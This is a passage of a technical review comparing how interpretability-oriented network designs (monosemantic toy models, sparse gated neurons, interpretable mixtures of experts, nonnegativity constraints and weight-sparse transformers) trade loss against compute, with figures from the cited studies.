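*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) reports a case where a real reduction in polysemanticity did not raise the loss, although the SoLU results might suggest that it always does. The main task started with 512 features, each present in one input out of 64. A fixed random matrix compressed these into 64 numbers, and a network with one layer of ReLU neurons had to recover the originals. Because the researchers chose the features, they could check which ones each neuron responded to. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response to all the features presented one at a time.

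With 1,024 neurons, networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, and another 5 had two each. So the task had several equally good solutions, some much easier to interpret than others, and the learning rate affected which one training found.

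Jermyn and colleagues then looked for a way to steer training towards the readable solution. They noticed that monosemantic neurons had negative biases. A bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum, and a negative one keeps a ReLU neuron from firing unless its input is strong enough to overcome it. They started every bias near −1, so no neuron fired at first. A gentle decay then moved the biases towards zero until neurons began to fire and learning could start. They switched the decay off for the second half of training, so the finished network was a solution to the original task without any penalty.

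The effect on the loss depended on how many neurons the network had:

| Neurons | Loss with a negative starting bias, compared with a zero starting bias |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | No visible difference |
| 256 to 512 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | Lower |

Jermyn and colleagues tentatively suggest that polysemanticity compensates for having too few neurons. Once a network has at least one neuron per feature, a monosemantic solution suits the task better. In a variant where the network had to output absolute values, the more monosemantic solutions had lower loss. But almost no monosemantic neurons remained when a typical input contained many more features than the 64 numbers could represent.

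In these experiments, making room for every feature requires more neurons. Doubling the number of neurons doubles the network's arithmetic, so adding them increases compute even if the loss doesn't rise. Jermyn and colleagues tried to offset this increase by deleting connections at random, but even modest deletion raised the loss so much that dense layers did better for the same compute. The experiments also had 512 known features, and nobody knows how many features a language model would need.

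### Penalising activations inside the model

Designers can also add an L1 penalty on neuron activations, which makes training sacrifice some accuracy to lower the activations. The strength of the penalty is difficult to set. In experiments by Jermyn and colleagues, a penalty that was too strong hurt performance on the task, and one that was too weak left the neurons polysemantic. At the best setting they found, the network was about as monosemantic as one with a negative starting bias, and its loss was similar or slightly higher. The two methods can be combined because the bias only steers training towards one of the existing solutions, while the penalty changes which solutions are best.

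The penalty worked less well in transformers. When Yang and colleagues tried it on their chess models, it did little to reduce the number of active neurons and was hard to tune, so they switched to ReLU and top-k selection. Across several model sizes, coverage usually improved as fewer neurons fired, with larger gains in bigger models, though the sparsest settings weren't always the best. In their direct comparison of activation functions, however, the ReLU model scored below GeLU on coverage and reconstruction, as the table above shows. Even within one study, then, activation sparsity alone does not reliably improve interpretability.

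Widening the MLP helped more consistently. With the residual stream fixed at 512 numbers, an MLP 16 times as wide raised coverage to 0.53. A model with the standard fourfold width and an added sparse autoencoder scored 0.45 with similar total parameters. But making a dense layer four times as wide quadruples its arithmetic, the same problem Jermyn and colleagues ran into.

### Sparsely gated linear neurons

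A gate can avoid most of that computation by selecting which neurons to run. In a mixture of experts, the gate is called a router, and it selects among blocks of neurons called experts. In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, Schug (2026) shrank each expert to one neuron and removed its activation function. This design, sgatlin (short for sparsely gated linear neurons), replaces every MLP layer in a transformer.

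Schug's layers have 16 parallel channels, each with its own neurons. One of the larger layers in the study has 10,000 neurons per channel, 160,000 in all, and processes a token as follows:

1. The layer compresses the token's vector from 896 numbers to a query of 128 numbers, which all the channels share.
2. Each channel uses the query to compute two lists of 100 scores. Every neuron corresponds to one pair of scores, one from each list, so 200 scores are enough to rank 10,000 neurons.
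3. The channel selects its 8 highest-ranking neurons and uses their scores as gate values. The remaining 9,992 neurons do nothing.
4. Each selected neuron multiplies the token's vector by its input weights to get a single number. It multiplies that number by its gate value and then by its output weights.
5. The layer adds up the results from all 128 selected neurons.

For one channel, the output is:

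output = Σ gᵢ · (input weightsᵢ · z) · output weightsᵢ

Here z is the token's vector, gᵢ is a neuron's gate value, and the sum runs over the selected neurons. Once the gates are fixed, the layer is a linear map, which researchers can study with standard matrix tools. The layer as a whole isn't linear because the gates depend on z.

At these sizes, the layer needs about 0.75 million multiplications per token, about 70% of which go to choosing the neurons. A GeLU layer with 2,304 neurons, from the same size class, needs about 4.1 million. A developer can therefore train on more text or build a larger model with the same compute.

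Schug tested the design with an isoFLOP comparison at four budgets: 10^17, 6 × 10^17, 10^18 and 6 × 10^18 operations. The models had up to 4 billion parameters and used the SlimPajama text dataset. The alternatives were two dense layers, a conventional mixture of 16 experts, and PEER, an earlier design whose experts are also single neurons. The mixture-of-experts models beat the dense models, and sgatlin improved on the dense layers at every budget. Schug describes sgatlin's performance across all the designs more cautiously as "competitive", so its advantage over the best sparse alternatives is less clear.

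Schug then put an activation function back into a model with 1.2 billion parameters, trained with the largest budget:

| Version | Test perplexity | Loss compared with sgatlin |
|---|---|---|
| sgatlin, no activation function | 18.19 | – |
| With PEER's router instead | 18.30 | 0.006 nats higher |
| With Swish | 20.64 | 0.126 nats higher |
| With GeLU | 20.84 | 0.136 nats higher |
| With ReLU | 21.09 | 0.148 nats higher |

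Making the neurons linear, which makes the layer easier to analyse, also lowered its loss by at least 0.126 nats. Schug concludes that selecting neurons already supplies the nonlinearity the network needs. A second nonlinearity may do harm because so few neurons are active. A ReLU, for example, would discard the contribution of any selected neuron whose weighted sum was negative. The result doesn't show that linear neurons would help in an ordinary MLP, where removing the activation function would reduce the whole layer to a single linear map.

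The comparison covers only small training runs. Schug's largest budget, 6 × 10^18 operations, equals the smallest in the Chinchilla paper's isoFLOP experiments. Schug also chose the learning rate and other training settings using a dense model, so any resulting bias should favour the dense baselines.

The evidence on interpretability comes from a much smaller, four-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Schug recorded which neurons the gates chose for each token and found that related tokens often used similar sets. Characters' names clustered together near pronouns, and the gates for "dog" resembled those for other animals. For "wore", even the tokens with the most similar gates had no apparent connection to it. Schug also ran the model on a sentence about one noun using the gates from a sentence about another. This moved the prediction part of the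 way towards the second noun's adjective, which Schug calls a moderate effect. Schug didn't run the same tests on a dense model, so the results show some readable structure but not how much more interpretable sgatlin is than its baseline.

### Mixtures of experts built for interpretability

Yang and colleagues' MoE-X keeps conventional, multi-neuron experts but uses ReLU inside each one so that many neurons output zero. The router also favors the experts that would have the fewest active neurons for a given token. Counting those neurons directly would require running every expert, so the router estimates the count from the mean and variance of each expert's weights.

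On chess, with active parameters matched, MoE-X had a loss of 0.211, against 0.213 for the dense GeLU model and 0.212 for a Switch Transformer, a standard mixture of experts. Its reconstruction score was 0.840, compared with 0.608 for the dense model and 0.734 for Switch. Most of the gain over Switch came from the ReLU, which cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166 and by itself raised reconstruction to 0.829. MoE-X started from a dense model's weights, which may give it an unfair advantage in loss over the dense baselines.

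On ordinary text, MoE-X had lower perplexity than GPT-2, but this is not a fair measure of its cost. The small version of MoE-X used 180 million parameters per token, compared with GPT-2's 124 million, and the medium versions used 555 million and 354 million. Switch is the better baseline because its active parameters match. Converting the perplexities into nats gives these differences, where a positive number means that MoE-X did worse:

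| Test text | Small models | Medium models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | +0.056 | −0.043 |
| LAMBADA | +0.017 | +0.025 |
| WikiText-103 | −0.032 | −0.011 |
| WikiText-2 | +0.090 | +0.013 |

The small MoE-X model is worse than Switch on three of the four texts, by an average of about 0.03 nats over all four. The medium model is about level with Switch on average. Two sizes are too few to show that the gap shrinks with scale, especially as MoE-X is better than Switch on some texts and worse on others.

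*Monet*, by Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), uses far more experts, with 262,144 in each layer. It builds the idea behind sparse autoencoders into the pretraining of a mixture of experts. It assembles the experts from shared parts, so the number of parameters grows only with the square root of the number of experts. In the chess test by Yang and colleagues, its two variants had losses of 0.210 and 0.212, no worse than the dense model's, but their coverage scores, 0.312 and 0.283, were below the dense model's 0.356. Yang and colleagues suspect that the shared parts prevent the experts from working independently. If so, the sharing that keeps the parameter count down may also make the experts harder to interpret. Sgatlin ranks its neurons with a similar pairing scheme but gives each neuron its own weights, so it would be a natural candidate for the same chess test.

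Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, made the most careful measurement of lost performance among these designs, though they had the more modest goal of recording why a router chose one expert over another. They gave the routers a running vector of 128 numbers that the experts do not receive. Each layer adds an update to this vector, and later routers take the sum as input. The vector's contribution to any later routing choice therefore splits exactly into one part per earlier layer.

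They built models of about 1.4 billion parameters from two small open models, SmolLM2 and Gemma, and trained each version three times on about 30 billion tokens:

| Base model | Extra operations per token | Change in perplexity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 0.6% | +0.19% | +0.12% to +0.25% |
| Gemma | 0.3% | −0.06% | −0.45% to +0.32% |

A rise of 0.19% in perplexity is only 0.002 nats. The routers did use the new vector. When Javat and Kazakov removed its contribution, the chosen pair of experts changed in 88% of decisions for SmolLM2 and 70% for Gemma. Average accuracy on four tasks fell by 0.05 points for SmolLM2 and 0.16 points for Gemma. The interval for Gemma ran from a loss of 1.66 points to a gain of 1.35, so it included drops larger than the one-point limit the researchers had set in advance.

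The performance loss is small partly because the design constrains the model so little. The experts' neurons remain as polysemantic as before, and the routers still take the ordinary token vector as input, though the record doesn't cover that vector's influence. Javat and Kazakov also found that existing methods could recover related information from an unmodified mixture of experts after training.

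### When sparsity saves compute and when it costs performance

With SoLU or an activation penalty, the network computes every neuron and then suppresses most of them. The suppressed neurons require as much arithmetic as before, so unless special code skips the zeros, no saved compute offsets any loss of capacity. A router skips neurons before computing them, and the developer can use the saved operations for more neurons or more training. Sparsity improves efficiency when those additions improve performance more than the skipped neurons would have.

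The sgatlin layer described above stores about 287 million neuron weights, roughly 70 times as many as the GeLU layer from its size class. This makes it a good choice for a developer who is short of compute but a poor one for a developer who is short of memory. Similarly, the single-neuron experts of Ternovtsii and Bilak roughly matched a dense model with equal computation but fell well behind one with equal parameters.

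Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, found the same trade-off in toy models that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. The mixtures of experts had less superposition than a dense model with the same total number of parameters, but their reconstruction error was about 0.03 to 0.08 higher. This error gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Each mixture ran only a fifth to a quarter of its experts on any input, so the dense model did four to five times as much computation in its hidden layer. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that sparsity may make models more interpretable without sacrificing performance. That is plausible at equal compute, but their equal-parameter comparison doesn't show it.

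Operation counts also overstate the efficiency of sparse designs on current hardware. Schug warns that the isoFLOP results don't translate directly into training time, because today's chips are better suited to dense arithmetic. Javat and Kazakov timed their models on a single GPU and found that the extra vector slowed one family and sped up the other, depending on the implementation.

The choice of baseline has also changed, because many leading language models are already mixtures of experts, which their developers adopted for efficiency. Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found that neurons in such experts are less polysemantic than those in dense layers. Across the twelve models they tested, neurons were less polysemantic when fewer experts ran at once. A developer who uses a mixture of experts may therefore get some interpretability without giving up performance.

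It also means that beating a dense model no longer shows that an interpretability constraint does not reduce performance, because an ordinary mixture of experts would probably beat the dense model too. The relevant measure is the gap between an interpretable sparse model and the best sparse model designed only for performance. MoE-X ranged from 0.04 nats better to 0.09 nats worse, and for the routing record the gap was at most about 0.002 nats on average. Nobody has published such a comparison at the scale of the 50-billion-parameter SoLU model, where the gain in interpretability had mostly disappeared.

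## Nonnegative weights and activations

A nonnegativity constraint restricts the signs of a network's weights or activations, whereas SoLU and mixtures of experts limit how many neurons respond at once. If the weights cannot be negative, a stronger input can raise a neuron's activation but never lower it. With nonnegative activations, a feature is either absent or present in some amount. A network can have either constraint without the other.

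### Why cancellation makes a network hard to read

Zurada's lecture abstract *Towards Better Understanding of Data* (2014) gives the cancellation of terms inside networks as one reason they are hard to understand. Nonnegative matrix factorisation, an older statistical method, avoids this cancellation by approximating a table of nonnegative numbers, such as the pixel brightnesses of many photographs, as the product of two smaller nonnegative tables. One lists parts, and the other lists how much of each part goes into each photograph. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Lee and Seung from 1999 in which the nonnegativity constraint helped to recover interpretable parts of faces.

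A drawing with three regions (head, eyes and glasses) shows the difference. A face without glasses is (1, 1, 0). Suppose a signed dictionary has one entry for a face with glasses, (1, 1, 1), and one for glasses alone, (0, 0, 1). It can describe the bare face by subtraction:

(1, 1, 0) = 1 · (1, 1, 1) − 1 · (0, 0, 1)

Both entries are active and contain glasses, but the drawing has none. This cannot happen in a nonnegative code. The third number is zero, and a sum of nonnegative terms is zero only if every term is zero. Every entry that contains glasses must therefore be inactive, so the dictionary needs a separate entry for the bare face.

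This argument requires both the coefficients and the dictionary entries to be nonnegative. If only the coefficients are, the entries (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, −1) cancel just as before. In most sparse autoencoders, only the coefficients are nonnegative.

### What nonnegative weights rule out

Chorowski and Zurada (2015), in *Learning Understandable Neural Networks With Nonnegative Weight Constraints*, reported that making neurons' weights nonnegative improves interpretability. With a ReLU, however, the constraint severely limits what a network can compute. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, explain that such a network can represent only functions that are increasing (they never fall when an input rises) and convex (their graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points). The reasoning goes layer by layer:

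1. Each input, taken as a function of itself, is a straight line, which is both increasing and convex.
2. Adding increasing convex functions with nonnegative weights gives another increasing convex function.
3. Applying a ReLU, which is itself increasing and convex, preserves both properties.
4. The next layer therefore starts from increasing convex functions, and the argument repeats.

Many simple relationships fail this test. For example, a quantity that rises and then levels off might have values 0, 1 and 1 at x = 0, 1 and 2. A convex function's value at 1 cannot exceed the average of its values at 0 and 2, which here is ½. The convex fit with the smallest maximum error has values ¼, ¾ and 1¼, which are off by ¼ at every point. More neurons or more training cannot reduce that error, so the constraint raises the lowest achievable loss in this case.

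Nonnegative weights can also limit networks that use other activations. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022), which mainly studies neurons that switch between two values at a threshold, proves that networks with nonnegative weights can need many more neurons than unconstrained networks to approximate increasing functions.

### Repairs and what they add

One fix is to combine the ordinary ReLU with a reflected ReLU, −ReLU(−x), which keeps negative sums and sets positive ones to zero. A single reflected neuron with input x − 1, plus a constant 1, reproduces the levelling-off example exactly. Sartor and colleagues prove that a network with three hidden layers that alternate between the two functions can fit any increasing function at any finite set of points. A reflected neuron takes no more arithmetic than an ordinary one, but a network may need many of them.

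Training can still be difficult. *Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* (2020), which also mixes the two functions, resets negative weights to zero after each update to enforce the constraint. It warns that hard constraints on weights can lead training to a poor solution. Older designs used bounded functions such as the sigmoid. Sartor and colleagues note that a bad starting point can push neurons that use these functions to their limits, where the slope is almost zero and learning is slow.

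Mixed activations do not help with decreasing relationships. For those, a designer can supply every input twice, once as x and once as −x, which doubles the number of inputs. Leaving the first layer's weights unconstrained has the same effect without the duplication, since a weight of −2 on x is equivalent to a weight of 2 on −x. With ReLUs, the output is still convex in the inputs, but it can now decrease as well as increase.

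Constraining only the later layers can preserve more of a network's expressive power. *Exploiting Layerwise Convexity of Rectifier Networks with Sign Constrained Weights* (2017) proves that a network with two hidden layers can separate any number of pattern sets when only its second hidden layer and output layer are restricted to negative weights. This restriction adds no operations per neuron, but the unconstrained first layer can again let parts cancel each other.

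A more general repair uses two streams. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, split any trained ReLU network into two streams with nonnegative weights, whose difference equals the original output. For one neuron with positive evidence a and negative evidence b, the split is:

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b

If a is 5 and b is 4, the neuron's output of 1 becomes 5 in one stream and 4 in the other. Every original weight acts in both streams, so the number of multiplications doubles, or quadruples if the code doesn't skip the zeros that the split creates.

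The two streams also grow, because nothing cancels until the final subtraction. In VGG16, an image network, Zimmermann and Loho saw activations of about 10^18 and numerical errors of about 10^9 until they shifted or rescaled the streams. In exact arithmetic, the split leaves accuracy unchanged because it computes the same function.

### Accuracy with nonnegative weights

Zimmermann and Loho also trained constrained networks from scratch on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They used Maxout neurons, which output the larger of two weighted sums and are also increasing and convex. The table gives median test accuracy over ten runs for a fully connected network (MLP) and a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image.

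| Design | MLP | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 98.39% | 99.19% |
| All weights nonnegative | 98.30% | 98.50% |
| All but the first layer nonnegative | 98.36% | 99.16% |
| Difference of two nonnegative networks | 98.55% | 98.06% |
| Difference of two unconstrained networks | 98.47% | 97.94% |

The fully constrained MLP scores 0.09 points lower than the unconstrained one, a difference well within the spread between runs. The fully constrained convolutional network scores 0.69 points lower, which means about 85% more errors. Removing the constraint from its first layer eliminates nearly all of the difference.

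The performance loss attributed to the sign constraint depends on the baseline. The difference of two nonnegative convolutional networks is 1.13 points worse than a single unconstrained network, but the difference of two unconstrained networks is slightly worse still. The loss therefore comes from using two networks, not from the sign constraint.

Each digit's score can only rise as a pixel gets brighter, but the model can still classify digits because it predicts the one with the highest score. A bright pixel can count against a 3 by raising the score for an 8 more than the score for a 3. Comparing the scores therefore restores some of the subtraction that the weights cannot perform. MNIST is also an easy task, so these small losses are weak evidence about harder tasks.

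Penalizing negative weights is less strict than forbidding them. *Deep Learning of Nonnegativity-Constrained Autoencoders for Enhanced Understanding of Data* (2018) describes networks trained with L1 and L2 penalties on negative weights, which made most weights nonnegative. Before fine-tuning, their accuracy on digits, news documents and pictures of objects was comparable to that of ordinary networks, and after fine-tuning it was slightly lower.

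### Nonnegative contrastive learning

Nonnegative activations are much less restrictive than nonnegative weights, because the weights before and after them can still be negative. The most encouraging results come from contrastive learning, which trains an image network without labels. The network learns to give similar feature vectors to two altered copies of one image, and dissimilar vectors to different images. Similarity is measured by the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.

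Wang and colleagues point out that rotating all the feature vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged. For example, two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) are as dissimilar as two with (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Ordinary training therefore doesn't favour vectors whose individual entries have a clear meaning. A nonnegativity constraint rules out the second pair. Under this constraint, two images have a dot product of zero only if they share no active features, which encourages sparse vectors.

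Adding a ReLU to the network's output imposed the constraint with negligible extra computation. About 90% of the output's entries were then zero for any given image. In one case, 86 of 512 entries were zero for every image, which wastes capacity. Changing how gradients pass through the ReLU helped on two small datasets, but an ordinary ReLU worked better on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

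Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the learned features, three times for each method. On ImageNet-100, accuracy rose from 66.8% with ordinary features to 68.9% with nonnegative ones. These features came from the output layer, which researchers usually discard in favor of an earlier layer that the constraint affects only indirectly. Accuracy on the earlier layer rose less, from 68.7% to 69.4%. They also scored how much information each feature carries independently of the others. The top feature's score rose from 0.88 to 7.43, but the average over all features barely changed (0.47 against 0.48).

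The constraint also raised accuracy in ordinary supervised training, from 76.1% to 78.6%, when Wang and colleagues applied it to both the features and the weights that turn them into class scores. Adding a small network before the classifier instead raised accuracy to 78.4%, so most of that improvement was possible without the constraint. With the network in place, the constraint added only 0.8 points, bringing accuracy to 79.2%.

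The lack of cancellation can also lead a network to suppress accurate features. *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes a bird and a plane against the same sky. With signed features, the images could be (1, 1) and (1, −1), where the first entry stands for sky, and their dot product would be zero. With nonnegative features, the shared sky always adds to the similarity, so training pushes the network to suppress the sky feature. The paper proposes a gate that suppresses such shared features only while the network compares images.

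### Signed and nonnegative dictionaries

Most sparse autoencoders use nonnegative coefficients, so they need two entries to represent a feature with two opposite directions, where a signed code needs only one. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) shows a signed entry that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

The possible saving depends on how common such pairs are. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) calculate that if a fraction p of features belong to opposite pairs, a signed dictionary can be 1 − p/2 times the size of an unsigned one. If a fifth of features are paired, it needs 10% fewer entries.

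Signed codes have had lower reconstruction error in some experiments but not in others. Zhu and colleagues replaced top-k selection with a version that keeps the k entries furthest from zero, whatever their sign. On four language models with up to 4 billion parameters, the signed version had a lower error at most levels of sparsity, with the same dictionary size and k.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the same two methods and got the opposite result on real activations. With 4,096 entries and k = 40, the signed code's error was 0.177 against 0.166 on the language model Pythia-160M, and 0.235 against 0.217 on the image model DINOv2. When they ran Pythia on the reconstructions, its loss was 0.03 nats higher with the signed code. Signed codes did better on synthetic data, but Nelson and colleagues had generated those data from signed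 coefficients. They suggest that differences in training explain the conflict with the earlier study. The one clear advantage of signed dictionaries was that separate training runs produced more similar entries.

Wieciech and colleagues found that the effect of nonnegativity depends on which part of the model the dictionary describes. They compared signed and nonnegative versions of a gated autoencoder, which decides separately whether an entry is active and how strong it is. Both versions had 16,384 entries and an average L0 of 64. The table shows the change in R², the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction explains. Positive values mean the signed version had the higher R².

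| Activations | Pythia-1B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP output | +0.017 | +0.013 |
| Attention output | −0.008 | −0.006 |
| Residual stream | +0.0001 | −0.002 |

Wieciech and colleagues also report that the signed dictionary roughly matched a nonnegative one twice as large. The size difference overstates the signed dictionary's advantage, because many of the larger dictionary's entries were never active. In one comparison on Pythia's MLP outputs, 73% of the nonnegative dictionary's 32,768 entries were inactive, leaving about 8,800 in use, while the signed dictionary used over 16,000.

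Equal L0 also doesn't make the two codes equally easy to read, because someone interpreting a signed entry has to explain both its positive and negative directions. In a blinded check, Wieciech and colleagues rarely found that the two directions had opposite meanings they could name. A signed entry may often combine two unrelated features, which saves space but makes the entry polysemantic.

### How little is known about language models

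None of these studies trained a language model with nonnegative weights, so there is no loss gap to convert into compute. The dictionary comparisons use language models, but they constrain only a description of a trained model. The closest measurement of the effect of training with nonnegative activations is Yang and colleagues' chess comparison, in which ReLU did slightly worse than GeLU, whose outputs can be slightly negative.

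Two features of transformers would make a stricter constraint difficult. If every addition to the residual stream were nonnegative, a later layer could not subtract what an earlier one had written. Attention also multiplies activations together. Zimmermann and Loho extend their two-stream method to such products in theory, but (a − b)(c − d) expands into four products instead of one. They tested the method only on image networks.

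## Setting most weights to zero

Setting a weight to zero removes a connection. If most weights are zero, each neuron has so few connections that a person can sometimes trace every step from the input to a prediction. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025; ICML 2026), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers, with as few as one nonzero weight in a thousand, on Python code. In a mixture of experts, by contrast, almost all weights are nonzero.

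### How the training works

Most of the models have 8 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. The constraint covers the weights, the biases and the token embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each token at the input. Each training step has two parts:

1. AdamW, a standard optimiser, updates every weight, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each matrix, the method keeps the weights with the largest absolute values and resets the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction.

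Take a matrix of four weights that may keep two:

- Before the step: (0.80, 0, −0.30, 0)
- After AdamW: (0.78, 0.02, −0.31, −0.05)
- After the reset: (0.78, 0, −0.31, 0)

A removed weight can return only if a single update makes it larger than one of the weights the method would otherwise keep. Gao and colleagues suspect that their method searches the possible patterns of connections inefficiently. The method also leaves many neurons dead, meaning they never activate, even though it tries to leave each neuron at least four connections.

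Training starts with a dense model, in which any weight can be nonzero. The permitted L0, the number of nonzero weights, then falls linearly to its target over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. If the target is one nonzero weight in a hundred, a neuron ends up with inputs from about 20 of the 2,048 numbers in the residual stream.

The models also have mild activation sparsity. At each point where a layer reads, transforms or writes activations, the models keep only the quarter furthest from zero. This helped interpretability, but stricter limits worsened the trade-off between interpretability and loss. One component, a table of which token tends to follow which, stays dense because it is easy to understand and means the sparse weights don't have to memorise common pairs.

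### Scoring interpretability by pruning

A circuit is the part of a network that performs a particular task. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue some Python code. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15 nats, equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of about 86%:

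1. They attach an on/off switch to every node. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads or writes one number in the residual stream.
2. When a switch is off, the node's activation stays fixed at its average over the training data. This is called mean ablation.
3. They train the switches to minimise the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes that remain on.
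4. They adjust the number of nodes until the loss is exactly 0.15, then count the edges, which are the nonzero weights connecting the remaining nodes.

A model's score is the geometric mean of its edge counts over the 20 tasks, and a lower score is better. Scoring requires tuning, which takes 256 pruning runs for each task, or about 5,000 for each model.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The four main components have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, so a researcher might be able to trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

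Other circuits are harder to isolate. The six main channels of a circuit that counts nested brackets have 283 edges, and parts that the researchers left out of their description add 1,217 more. The researchers still predicted from this partial description that the model would make mistakes on long lists, because the circuit averages a bracket signal over the preceding text and a long list should dilute it. The unpruned model did make these mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability.

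### How loss and circuit size trade off

At equal pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's. Ablating only a circuit's few nodes severely damaged performance on the task, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

Gao and colleagues plotted loss against circuit size for models with 0.9 to 14.8 million nonzero weights. The best combinations form a frontier, along which a model can improve on one measure only by getting worse on the other. Three changes had different effects:

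| Change | Loss | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total | Higher | Smaller |
| More total weights, same number nonzero | Lower | Smaller |
| More training tokens | Lower | Generally larger |

Adding weights while keeping L0 fixed improves both measures because there are more possible connections to select during training and each neuron has fewer actual connections. But doubling a model's width quadruples the number of entries in a typical matrix, and on ordinary hardware each extra zero takes as much computation as a nonzero weight.

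Training on more tokens didn't generally improve the frontier. A developer who trains a sparse model for longer to recover lost performance may therefore give up some interpretability, which measuring loss alone wouldn't reveal.

Circuit size is also only a proxy for interpretability. In a separate test, the researchers allowed each node in a circuit only two values, to see whether its features were simply on or off. The results were noisy, but models with more nonzero weights generally did better, the opposite of the trend for circuit size.

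The paper reports that preserving interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. Barez and colleagues list the same limit in their November 2026 survey.

### The compute cost

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more training and inference compute than dense models of comparable capability. For training, that is a compute-equivalent of 0.001 to 0.01, compared with roughly 0.25 to 0.7 for plain SoLU.

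On the Chinchilla fit, a compute-equivalent of 0.01 to 0.001 means the sparse model's reducible loss is two to three times the baseline's. The conversion is rough because the Chinchilla models were trained on ordinary text and the sparse models on synthetic Python code.

In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the paper's authors writes that weight sparsity comes at "a terrible cost". In return, it guarantees that features interact through few connections, without the many small interfering weights found in dense models.

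The estimate includes both the arithmetic wasted on zeros and any performance lost because connections are missing. Better hardware and software could eliminate only the wasted arithmetic.

### Why hardware wastes the zeros

A 2,048 by 2,048 weight matrix has about 4.2 million entries. If one in a hundred is nonzero, only about 42,000 multiplications per token affect the result. A dense kernel, the GPU program for ordinary matrix multiplication, still performs all 4.2 million.

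The kernel can't easily skip the zero weights because a GPU's fastest circuits, called tensor cores, work on whole blocks of neighbouring numbers. The nonzero weights are scattered, so only about 8% of 16-by-16 blocks would be all zeros. Efficient kernels use much larger blocks, which would be all zeros even less often.

A sparse kernel can use the GPU's general-purpose cores instead, but these are much slower. Gao and colleagues cite figures for NVIDIA's H100 of about 989 trillion operations per second with tensor cores and 60 trillion without them. Skipping 99% of the multiplications would therefore make the calculation at most six times faster, before counting the time to look up each weight's position. In their tests, the general-purpose cores were faster only when fewer than 1% of weights were nonzero.

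Tensor cores can also exploit a regular pattern with at least two zeros in every group of four weights, but this at most doubles the speed. The researchers argue that even a chip designed for scattered weights couldn't match dense hardware, because the wiring for arbitrary connections takes up space. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) addresses a related problem with software kernels that exploit irregular zeros in activations, produced by an L1 penalty. These kernels sped up inference by up to 30% and training by up to 24%.

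Training is harder to speed up than inference. For each matrix, a training step needs three multiplications of about equal size:

- The forward calculation uses the sparse weights.
- The gradient passed back to earlier layers also uses the sparse weights.
- The gradient for the weights themselves is the product of two dense matrices.

A perfect sparse kernel would speed up only the first two. The gradual tightening of L0 limits the savings further. With a final density of 1% and the usual schedule, about 26% of the weights are nonzero on average during training. Training therefore needs at least (0.26 + 0.26 + 1)/3, or about half, of the dense operations, ignoring any savings from sparse activations.

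So even perfect kernels would only halve the training compute unless the method also changed. Gao and colleagues suggest approximating the weight gradient, since the method uses only a few of its entries. They also tried tightening L0 within the first few steps and got similar final losses. None of these obstacles applies at inference, where an ideal machine could skip 99% of the multiplications.

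### What sparsity costs when zeros are free

Scaling laws for sparse pretraining help to separate wasted arithmetic from lost performance, because they compare models by their number of nonzero weights. Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, fitted a law of this form to language and image models:

L(S, N, D) = [p(1 − S)^q + r] / N^α + G/D^β + L_floor

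This is the Chinchilla formula with two changes. N counts only the nonzero weights, and the bracket depends on S, the fraction of weights that are zero. The constants p, q and r are fitted. As S rises, the bracket shrinks towards r, so the loss falls.

Sparse models therefore outperform dense ones with the same number of nonzero weights and the same data. A plausible reason is that training determines which weights stay nonzero. But the gains shrink quickly, and the fit covers only models with up to 87.5% zeros. When one weight in 64 remained, Frantar and colleagues sometimes saw slightly worse performance, which they attributed to imperfect pruning and optimisation.

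Even with equal data, these models take more compute to train than dense models with the same number of nonzero weights, because they also start out dense. On their schedule, training a model with 75% zeros takes about 2.1 times as many operations if the hardware skips every zero, and 4 times as many if it skips none.

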